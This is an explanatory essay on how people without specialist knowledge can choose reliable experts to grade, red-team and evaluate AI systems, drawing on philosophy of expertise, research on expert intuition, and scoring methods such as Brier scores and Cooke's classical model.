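# How non-experts can identify reliable experts to supervise AI systems

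## The problem of judging experts without being one

AI developers, governments and companies that buy AI systems depend on people to supervise those systems by correcting their answers, looking for faults, and deciding whether they are safe enough to use. Much of this work needs specialist knowledge that the people doing the hiring lack. This is a case of what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, in which a novice has to choose between experts without being able to rely on their own opinions about the field. An expert has far more true beliefs about the field than most people, and the skill to answer new questions in it. An overseer is any person whose judgment helps to correct, approve or stop an AI system, and a signal is anything a novice can observe about a candidate that may predict reliability.

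Suppose a manager at an AI company has never studied biology. The company has paid two biologists to grade a model's explanation of why a cell culture died. One marks the explanation correct, and the other marks it wrong, writing that the model has confused two proteins. Both have doctorates and sound sure. The manager has to pick one grade because it will go into the data that trains the next model. A third biologist could break the tie, but the manager has no better way to assess the third than the first two.

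Disagreements like this are common. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the same AI-produced analyses of lung cancer data, and their scores for overall quality differed by 0.67 points on average. The study was designed to test whether added "skills" improved the AI agents' work, and the measured improvement was 0.39 points, smaller than the gap between the raters. That sample was small, but there is plenty of disagreement in larger studies too. Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) judged whether answers from five models were correct, and agreed with one another 80 to 89% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because two graders who mark nearly every answer as wrong will usually match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 means chance-level agreement, 1 perfect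 agreement), was between 0.56 and 0.66.

Agreement among experts also varies by field. For *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts labeled whether an AI answer stated, contradicted or did not address a given claim. Their agreement on a similar chance-corrected scale was 0.75 for sepsis and 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure rests on only 16 items. Experts may disagree because they read vague instructions differently, not because they lack knowledge, and *Thomson* (2026) recommends screening the guidelines for gaps before any expert sees them. A manager who cannot follow the biology will struggle to tell whether a disagreement comes from a vague question or a biologist's mistake.

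### Plato, Hardwig and Goldman

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the standard modern statement of the difficulty, which it calls the novice/2-expert problem. When two people who claim expertise disagree, the problem is whether a novice can be justified in trusting one more than the other without first learning the field. Goldman assumes the novice lacks the time, money or ability to learn it. He also distinguishes this problem from how experts assess each other. A biologist can compare a colleague's answers with their own, or ask about the colleague from other biologists whose answers they have already compared in this way. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls both methods calibration. A novice can't use either method because they have no answers of their own to compare.

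Grundmann, in *Experts*, separates two tasks that are easy to confuse: telling a genuine expert from a false one, and finding the better of two genuine experts who disagree. A manager who is hiring faces the first task. When the two biologists disagree on a grade, the manager may face either, because the manager does not know whether both are competent.

The doubt that a novice can do any of this is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Socrates imagines a person who can recognize knowledge in general but knows no medicine. To test a doctor, this person would have to consider cases of health and disease and judge whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in them, which requires knowing medicine. A pretender and a real doctor therefore look alike to everyone except another doctor. Socrates assumes that the tester must understand the doctor's words and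 actions to assess them. But a patient's recovery is evidence that doesn't require this understanding, and much of Goldman's answer builds on evidence of that kind.

Hardwig (1985) defends reliance on experts in *Epistemic Dependence* but reaches a similar doubt. Nobody has time to gather the evidence for everything they believe, so Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe something by having good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. But the layperson often cannot carry out the expert's inquiry, weigh its results or even understand them, and so is "in no position to determine whether the person really is an expert." Good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and asking other experts means relying on them too. When experts disagree, Hardwig grants that the layperson has no method for deciding between them and must either suspend belief or choose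 on some nonrational basis. The manager could suspend belief by leaving disputed answers out of the training data, but this would remove the hard cases for which the company hired biologists.

In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described such trust as at least partly "blind". Goldman objects that blind trust would leave the layperson with no rational justification for believing any expert. Their positions are closer than the word "blind" suggests. Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. Goldman concedes that a novice usually lacks the expert's own reasons, but claims that the novice may have other reasons, about the people involved, for thinking one expert's case is better than a rival's. The remaining dispute is over how often novices have such reasons and how far those reasons can be trusted, which is largely an empirical question.

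Miller and Freiman survey the later debate in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. Several philosophers side with Goldman, pointing out that a listener can often draw on repeated confirmation, evidence of a speaker's sincerity and competence, and a history of successful predictions. Miller defends Hardwig, arguing that scientists sometimes announce discoveries based on defective evidence and that listeners can't tell these announcements from well-founded ones. Miller is concerned with the nature of knowledge, but the point also matters in practice, because good evidence that a biologist is generally reliable doesn't show that a particular grade came from careful work.

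### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. Knowing more than most people is not enough, because in a field where nearly everyone is badly wrong, a person can do that just by avoiding a few common errors. Grundmann gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull.

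A reputed expert, by contrast, is someone many people believe is an expert, whether or not they are right. Goldman also recognizes a weaker sense of the word, which covers people who are largely wrong about the field's main questions but have mastered the evidence and the opinions of leading researchers, and so would probably do well in a job interview.

Under Goldman's first definition, an expert could have more true beliefs than most people "and/or" fewer false ones. Scholz and Coady objected that it is easy to have few false beliefs, as Croce explains in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*. Croce gives the example of an herbalist who suspends judgment on everything about an experimental cancer drug. The herbalist believes nothing false about the drug but is useless to the patient, while the oncologists testing it will certainly get some things wrong. An employer would make the same mistake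 by rewarding graders for making few errors while letting them skip the hard questions.

Grundmann raises a different objection, using the example of Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician and answers any question at once. Max can therefore give true answers on demand, but he is still not a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that an expert must have more evidence than most people, must reason from it better, and must reach a sufficient level of competence by doing so. A grader who pastes every question into a chatbot is in Max's position. An employer might not care where the answers come from, but the grader will fail on the questions the chatbot gets wrong, which are the ones where the developer most needs a person.

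Hardwig objected that if experts are defined by having true views, it is often impossible to say who they are, even for the experts themselves. He preferred to look for sustained and relevant inquiry, which outsiders can observe more easily. For supervising AI systems, the definition based on truth is still the better target, because a wrong grade gives the model bad feedback however diligent the grader was. Years of inquiry are then one signal among others, and how well they predict correct judgment needs to be tested.

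### When a novice can check

Goldman answers Plato's argument by distinguishing two kinds of claim. Esoteric claims belong to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell whether they are true, while exoteric claims are ones a novice can check. The same claim can change from one kind to the other. Goldman's example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 this was esoteric to ordinary people, who could only guess whether it was true. On the day of the eclipse, anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. If one person's predictions of this kind repeatedly turn out true, novices can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

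The same reasoning applies outside astronomy. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can see that the car runs after the mechanic's repair. Goldman adds that many such successes are too specific to be luck, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works from tens of thousands. Grades are easier to get right by luck. Someone who chooses between "correct" and "wrong" by flipping a coin has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five grades in a row right, so about three in a hundred such candidates would have a perfect record after five grades.

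Novices cannot always check an expert's track record. Goldman admits that a juror cannot collect an expert witness's past record. Grundmann notes that history, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions like those of eclipses, and that many scientific predictions are tested in laboratories, with results that laypeople cannot interpret. In the manager's case, a laboratory could repeat the culture with the suspect protein corrected, and anyone could then learn whether the cells lived. For a question about a rare drug interaction, there might never be a comparable check. Goldman's partial remedy is to let the few experts whom novices have verified vouch for others, including the people they trained.

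Goldman names five sources of evidence for choosing between experts:

- Arguments: the novice can watch how each expert supports a view and answers the other's objections, though Goldman warns that polish can pass for mastery.
- Agreement: the novice can ask how many other experts take each side, which adds evidence only if they did not simply copy one another.
- Appraisals and credentials: the novice can consult meta-experts, people whose expertise lies in judging who is an expert, or rely on the degrees and accreditations that such people award.
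- Interests: the novice can look for a reason to lie or to lean, as in a study of new cancer drugs that Goldman cites, where 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions and only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did.
- Track record: the novice can compare an expert's past answers with what turned out to be true, and Goldman thinks this may be the best source of all.

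The drug figures do not show that anyone distorted results, since companies may choose to sponsor studies they expect to go well. Grundmann is more skeptical than Goldman about the list as a whole and doubts that novices can apply most of it without already being experts.

### What a bad choice does in each role

A specialist labeler is a person with field knowledge who writes, ranks or grades material used to train or test an AI model. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe a business built on contracts with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers. Fast Company Middle East reports that others, including physicists and art critics, write sample problems, solutions and grading rubrics. If the developer picks a labeler who makes mistakes, training pushes the model toward those mistakes just as it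 would toward correct answers. In a test, a wrong answer key penalizes a model for answering correctly.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, shows how this can happen with well-qualified people. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions and reviewers with graduate degrees assessed them, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the test's organizers, the Center for AI Safety and the training-data company Scale AI. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, then had biologists and chemists examine the text-only questions in their fields. They found published evidence that directly conflicted with about 29% of the answers, according to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Scale AI's recheck gave 18%, and the same post mentions a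 rate of 25% on a health-focused subset, counted differently.

Even the lowest figure is high for an answer key. One reason may be that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Another may be that the organizers kept only questions that leading models failed. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

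Labelers' mistakes can also affect answers they never graded. Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers, and *Thomson* describes taking these judges' criteria from expert annotations and then validating the judges against expert annotations. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) proposes turning experts' reasoning into written standards that automated judges apply continuously. If the same mistaken expert supplies both the standards and the annotations used for validation, the judge will repeat the mistake across every answer it grades, and the validation will show good agreement.

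A red-teamer deliberately looks for harmful or faulty behavior in a model. Choosing the wrong red-teamer means that flaws go unfound, and the result may not reveal this, because a report with no findings looks the same whether the model is sound or the tester did not know where to look. For example, a chemist without the right specialty, asked whether a model gives dangerous help with synthesis, might dismiss a workable recipe as nonsense. When a red-teamer does find a flaw, the developer can often ask for a demonstration, so novices can more easily check what a red-teamer found than what the red-teamer missed.

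An outside evaluator is a person or body, not employed by the developer, who assesses a model or the developer's claims about its safety. False assurance from a poor evaluator may lead a government or buyer to drop precautions. A novice may be unable to check a verdict of "safe" for a long time, since often only a serious failure would show them that it was wrong. Evaluation also tends to span several fields, so the novice must decide what kinds of expert to look for before comparing candidates. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) leaves open how to identify the kinds of expertise an evaluation needs, how many experts of each kind are enough, and how to resolve disagreements among them.

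## Deciding what judgment is needed and whether anyone is good at it

Before comparing candidates, a novice has to decide what they should judge and then find out whether anyone judges it well. For the manager with the dead cell culture, "find a good biologist" is too vague, because whoever grades the model's explanation must know what the two proteins do, whether a fault in one of them would kill cells of this type, and whether contamination is a more likely cause. A biochemist might know the proteins well but have little experience with contamination, which people learn about by running cultures.

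Skill is uneven in this way in many fields. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, in *Domain General Models of Expertise* (2019), define expertise as measured performance on a field's tasks, and note that a musician may play well from memory but sight-read poorly. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Their example is auditors, who may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, in *What is an expert?* (2013), recommend defining what expertise each application requires, because one person may not be expert in every part of a problem. They also warn that self-ratings and simple measures of expertise do not necessarily predict performance.

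A usable description of the job states what material the expert will see, what question they must answer, which answers they may give, and what would show an answer to be wrong. For example, a manager might ask a biologist, "Given the lab protocol and the model's explanation, how probable is it that the named protein caused the cells to die?" Repeating the culture with that protein corrected would provide evidence for or against the answer. A vaguer question, such as "Is this a good explanation?", would let one biologist grade the science and another grade the writing.

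### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who often made good decisions after considering a single option. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure of his assessments even though results from the training school showed that they had almost no predictive value. But the two agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are observable signs correlated with the outcome, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

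Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. In research that Kahneman and Klein describe, these nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Infected infants show early signs, and the nurses had seen many infants and learned which ones fell ill. Stock traders get plenty of practice too, but any public information that predicted a stock's price would already have changed the price, so there is little for them to learn.

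Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used differences between tasks to explain why two groups of researchers disagreed about experts. Decision researchers, who were mostly skeptical, had mainly studied fields concerned with human behavior, such as clinical psychology. Cognitive researchers, who were more impressed, had studied fields such as physics, where the objects of study are stable. The review found expertise in astronomers, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

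Weather forecasting and long-range political forecasting show how much the conditions matter. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether the prediction was right, and can repeat the exercise hundreds of times a year. Even so, forecasters do better with routine temperature and rainfall than with hail, probably because hail gives them fewer cases to learn from. By contrast, Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that highly educated and experienced specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Their conclusion applies only to long-range forecasts, since later tournaments with shorter-range questions found people who were persistently accurate.

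Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, which infected them and made the hunches seem correct. An AI developer could create a milder version of this problem by telling labelers they were right whenever they matched the majority. The labelers would learn to predict the majority's answers, including its mistakes.

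Even without knowing the field, a novice can ask about both conditions by asking how soon and how often people in this job learn that they were wrong. A programmer who thinks a model's code will crash can run it and see. Someone who judges whether a model will behave well for years after its release has had few chances to be corrected, and neither seniority nor confidence makes up for that. Kahneman and Klein advise against relying on confidence, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

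The two conditions apply to judgments made by recognition. An engineer who calculates whether a new type of bridge will stand has never seen one succeed or fail, but can rely on theory that other people have tested. When a candidate claims to reason this way, the novice should ask whether the theory has a record of correct predictions in similar cases.

### Do experts beat non-experts?

The conditions help a novice judge whether to expect skill. Three checks can then show whether the experts have it. The first is to compare experts with intelligent people from outside the field on the same questions. If the outsiders are as accurate, the developer gains no accuracy by paying for credentials.

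GPQA, a 2023 test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, compared experts with skilled non-experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts, who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified afterwards. The non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web freely. Each question had four options, so random guessing would give 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers ((65 − 25) / 75) and the non-experts about 12%.

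This is good evidence of real expertise, but the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions in these fields, because the authors wrote these questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. A developer should avoid measuring the gap on GPQA Diamond, the best-known subset. Its 198 questions are those that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, so the selection guarantees a large gap.

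The non-experts in 2023 also had weaker AI help than is available now. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when the test came out, and later models have scored far higher. Non-experts using a current model today would probably score much higher than 34%. An employer who repeats the comparison should therefore decide whether both groups may use AI, and should bar it if the goal is to find people who can catch the AI's mistakes.

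Experts' advantage also depends on the kind of problem. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that it is greatest on moderately structured problems and weakest on very structured and very unstructured ones. In its experiment, which used a moderately ill-structured problem, experts selected fewer but more useful pieces of information than novices did, and made more accurate judgments. If the argument holds more widely, careful non-experts could do some highly structured labeling by following a checklist, and expensive specialists would add little on questions so open that nobody has a method for answering them.

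### Do experts agree with themselves and each other?

A novice can check a person's consistency without knowing the correct answers, by slipping some cases into the work twice. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) describes two properties that David Weiss and James Shanteau consider necessary for expert judgment: discrimination, or responding differently to different cases, and consistency, or responding similarly to similar ones. A grader who gives every answer seven out of ten is perfectly consistent but does not discriminate. Weiss and Shanteau's index is a ratio that rises as a person's answers vary more between cases and falls as they vary more on the same case.

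Inconsistency can reduce experts' accuracy more than people expect. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then used only each clinician's own judgments to build a statistical model of how much weight that clinician gave to each of the 11 scales in the profile. On new cases, the model, which applied the same weights every time, was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

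Passing this test does not prove skill, because people can be consistently wrong. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer whose readings are coherent but who has no skill. Failing the test is more informative. If a biologist grades the same explanation "correct" on Monday and "wrong" on Thursday, the manager can tell that at least one grade is a mistake, even without knowing which.

A novice can learn about a question, as well as about the experts, from how much the experts disagree. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The experts answered 21 questions drawn from four published or new rating schemes. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which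 counts near misses as partial agreement. The median was 0.58, but the values for single questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

Agreement was high where the experts could point to something in the text. It was 0.77 on how much practical advice the responder gave and 0.76 on whether the response explored the other person's experiences and feelings, but only 0.29 on whether the response communicated an understanding of them. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low figures to vague definitions and to questions that make raters guess at intentions, which they can't observe in a transcript. The same experts looked reliable on some questions and unreliable on others, so a developer who gets a result like 0.29 should try rewriting the question or splitting it into observable parts before replacing the experts.

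### Do experts beat the model?

The study of empathy also measured how closely AI models agreed with the experts. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median agreement was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the researchers used the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. Still, a developer that wanted a person to correct this model's ratings would have trouble showing that a fourth expert would do better than the model.

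The gap is larger in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates AI models acting as a panel of clinicians. The system chooses what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive (Lapid, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians working on the simulated cases scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

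Reference materials raised the human score by 14 points, so the score depends substantially on the rules of the test. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that in the 2025 version, 21 physicians worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and scored 19.9%. The physicians were also generalists. A hospital that wanted someone to check the system's diagnoses of rare blood diseases would hire a hematologist, and the study did not measure how well a hematologist would do. Anyone running this check should test the people who would do the supervising and give them the tools they would have at work.

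AI models can outscore even specialists in their own field, as tests in biology show. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology, and a companion test covers the same kind of practical knowledge for human pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an AI model called Beam, cites a finding by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, that a score of 31% on the companion test beats the median expert biologist, even though the biologists answered questions matched to their own specialties. A model can therefore outscore the typical specialist while getting two thirds of the questions wrong. Beam was among the highest-scoring models on the virology test, but its developers left out the 172 of 279 questions that include images. A virologist who scores lower than a model on text questions might still be better at reading a photograph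 of an infected culture, and finding out would require a separate test.

### Why a person with a lower score may still help

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The models were more accurate in almost every study. But a supervisor's job is to find the model's errors, and someone who forecasts less accurately than the model may still be good at that.

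People can often recognize a right answer they could not have found. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people think of "sky", but everyone sees that it fits. They also note that weaker chess players can follow a top player's brilliant move when someone leads them through it. Likewise, a physician who would have missed a rare disease may be able to confirm it once an AI system names it and lists the evidence. This will not always work, because a wrong diagnosis can also come with a convincing list of evidence.

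The person may also make different errors from the model. Suppose a model gets 83 of 100 cases right and a physician gets 36 right, as in Microsoft's study, and their errors are unrelated. The physician would then be right on about 6 of the model's 17 mistakes, but wrong on about 53 cases that the model got right. Replacing the model's answer whenever the two disagreed would therefore do far more harm than good. Investigating each disagreement would be safer, but it would mean reviewing at least 59 cases to find about 6 mistakes. In practice the physician would probably catch fewer, because a case that is hard for the model is often hard for the physician too.

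A developer needs to know how often a candidate catches the model's mistakes and how often they object to its correct answers. It can measure both by showing candidates a mix of right and wrong model outputs. A candidate with a middling score who rarely objects to correct answers and notices unusual cases may be more useful than a higher scorer who fails on the same cases as the model. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognize anomalous situations as a sign of genuine expertise.

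### Sorting questions by when anyone can check the answer

All of these comparisons except the one for consistency require someone to know the right answer. The written description of the job should therefore also include when a novice could learn whether an answer was right and what observation would show it.

| When a novice can check | Example | How to find people who are good at it |
|---|---|---|
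| Now | Does the model's code do what the customer asked? | Test candidates on cases with known answers |
| Later | Will the cell culture survive if the lab corrects the protein? | Record candidates' predictions and score them when the result arrives |
| Never, or too late to matter | Would the model have helped an attacker in a situation that never arose? | Rely on indirect signals and on skill at related questions that have answers |

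The boundaries depend on money and deadlines as well as on the subject. The question about the culture moves from "later" to "now" if the company can find an old experiment whose result the candidates have not seen. A verdict of "safe" that only a disaster could refute belongs in the last row. Many questions in that row contain smaller, checkable ones. For a rare drug interaction, for instance, a pharmacologist can look up whether the model correctly described how the body breaks down each drug. The novice should split such questions before looking for experts, and test candidates on the parts that can be checked.

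## Testing candidates on questions with known answers

A known-answer question is a test question whose answer the organizer has but doesn't show the candidate. Researchers who study expert judgment often call it a seed question, and people who run labeling projects call it a gold item. With enough of these questions, the manager with the dead cell culture could test biologists without knowing biology, by comparing their replies with the known answers. It is difficult, though, to get correct answers that no candidate has already seen.

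### Where a novice can get the answers

A manager choosing experts can ask candidates about something nobody knows yet. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, describes the ideal test question as one whose answer becomes known only after the experts have replied. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, imagine asking experts in November 2019 what percentage of European children had gone unvaccinated in recent years, when the only source was an official report due that December. The answers to such questions are hard to leak, but the manager has to wait for them and may need the experts sooner.

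Unpublished results are quicker. Hanea and Nane suggest using confidential reports on past *Salmonella* outbreaks, and an AI company could pay a laboratory for culture results it never published. Old public records can also work if candidates can't look them up during the test. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), an independent facilitator wrote the test questions from past changes in food prices, and only the analysts had the answers.

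A later test sometimes settles a case that was uncertain at first. A hospital may have scans from patients whose biopsies later showed what was wrong, and it can give candidates the scans without the biopsy results. The manager could similarly use a lab notebook that records a puzzling cell death and, some weeks later, the test that found the contamination, showing candidates only the pages from before the test. These cases may not be typical, because laboratories and hospitals are more likely to follow up worrying cases.

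If no event will settle a question, a separate group of experts can determine the answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to repair faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and other specialists then chose one version or merged the two. The novice still has to trust this group of experts, but the group only has to settle each question once, and the novice can then use that question to test many candidates.

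A new subject may have no data from which to write test questions. Hanea and Nane describe a case in which a parasite had recently appeared in a species of oyster, so the organizers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the original species. They call using past results from a neighboring subject a last resort, because nobody knows how well skill carries over. General-knowledge questions are even less suitable, and Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, rule out questions such as the population of Venice. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly outscored their students on technical questions but did only about as well as the students on questions outside the teachers' field.

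A novice will probably need help writing the test questions. Hanea and Nane recommend asking a couple of people from the field and then barring them from the panel, since they have seen the test. They also advise organizers to keep the answers out of any background reading sent to candidates, and to write the test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another.

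### The Brier score

Marking answers as right or wrong ignores how sure the candidate was, so the organizer can use the Brier score instead. For each question, candidates give the probability that a statement is true. The organizer takes the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

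Suppose two biologists estimate the probability that a certain protein killed the cells in each of two old cultures. Lab records show that it did in the first culture but not in the second. One biologist answers 0.9 and 0.6, and scores (0.1² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.185. The other answers 1 and 1, and scores (0² + 1²) / 2 = 0.5. Both leaned toward "yes" twice, so right-or-wrong marking would give each of them one out of two. Someone who admitted to knowing nothing and answered 0.5 both times would score 0.25, which is better than the overconfident biologist's score.

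Candidates get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating what they believe. If a biologist thinks a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 1 gives 0.30, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and states *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The candidate can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

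If the organizer averaged the gaps without squaring them, the same biologist would do better by exaggerating, expecting a score of 0.42 from saying 0.7 but only 0.30 from saying 1.

Brier scores are only comparable when everyone answers the same questions, because hard questions worsen everyone's score. If the company hires only the top scorer, candidates who expect to lose have less incentive to be honest and may gamble on extreme probabilities. Paying candidates a bonus that rises linearly as their Brier score falls would reduce this temptation.

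### Cooke's classical model

The answer to many questions is a quantity, such as the percentage of cells that will survive a treatment. Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a method for such questions in 1988, which became known as the classical model. Colson and Cooke list uses in volcanology, public health and investment banking.

For each seed question and each real question, the expert first gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of what they think the value could be. An expert who answers 30%, 50% and 70% is claiming a 90% chance that the true value lies between 30% and 70%, and even odds that it is above or below 50%.

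The organizer then counts how many of the true answers to the seed questions fell in each range. If the expert's percentages are right, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The calibration score measures how well the counts fit this pattern. It is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would, by chance, get counts at least as far from the pattern as these. Colson and Cooke give a simplified example with ten questions that checks only whether each answer fell inside the expert's 90% range. A well-calibrated expert would miss one question on average, three or more 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.

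The full version uses all four counts. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula: 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell in each interval, and *p* is the share that should have. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom turns the result into a probability. For two imaginary biologists, the scores come out like this:

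| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pattern | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Biologist A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Biologist B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range. The organizer sets that range wide enough to hold every expert's numbers and the true value, then adds 10% at each end. For each interval, the organizer divides the probability the expert gave it by its share of the range, takes the logarithm, and multiplies that by the probability. The score is the sum of the results. On a range of 0 to 100, biologist A, who typically answers 30, 50 and 70, would score about 0.55, while B, who typically answers 40,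 50 and 60, would score about 1.15.

The organizer multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Biologist A gets 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34, and B gets 0.006 × 1.15 = 0.007, so A would supply about 98% of the combined answer. B's information score was about twice A's because B gave narrower ranges, but B's calibration score was about a hundredth of A's. Colson and Cooke report that information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a study, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

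The last step is to set a cut-off below which an expert gets zero weight. The organizer tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores highest. Calleo notes that in practice one or two experts usually end up with nearly all the weight.

According to Colson and Cooke, the cut-off makes the method strictly proper in the long run, meaning that an expert does best over many questions by being honest. Calleo describes critics who object that the calibration score itself is not proper, and that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the organizer picks. A hiring test usually has far too few questions to count as the long run, so the Brier score is safer for yes-or-no questions.

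Calleo also reanalyzed 45 published studies that used the model, with 453 experts and a median of 10 seed questions. About 75% of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. These people had already been chosen as experts, so the result is a good reason to test candidates even when their qualifications look excellent. A person can know a great deal about a subject and still give ranges that are too narrow, so the low scores don't show that these experts knew little about their subjects.

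### How long the test has to be

A short test can easily give a misleading score. If a candidate gets a share *p* of answers right in the long run, the standard error of their score on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a candidate who is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 20 questions is √(0.16/20), or about 9 percentage points, so anywhere from 14 to 18 correct answers would not be unusual.

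Comparing two candidates takes more questions, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. With *n* questions each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.16 + 0.21)/*n*). For the 10-point gap to equal two standard errors, each candidate must answer about 150 questions. With 20 questions each, the weaker candidate would win or tie nearly 30% of the time.

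Giving both candidates the same questions usually helps, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. If only the stronger candidate is right on 15% of the questions and only the weaker one on 5%, about 76 questions are enough. Each extra known-answer question takes up experts' time, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes. If 150 questions would take too long, the manager can use a shorter test to reject clearly weak candidates, and keep adding known-answer questions to the work of those who pass.

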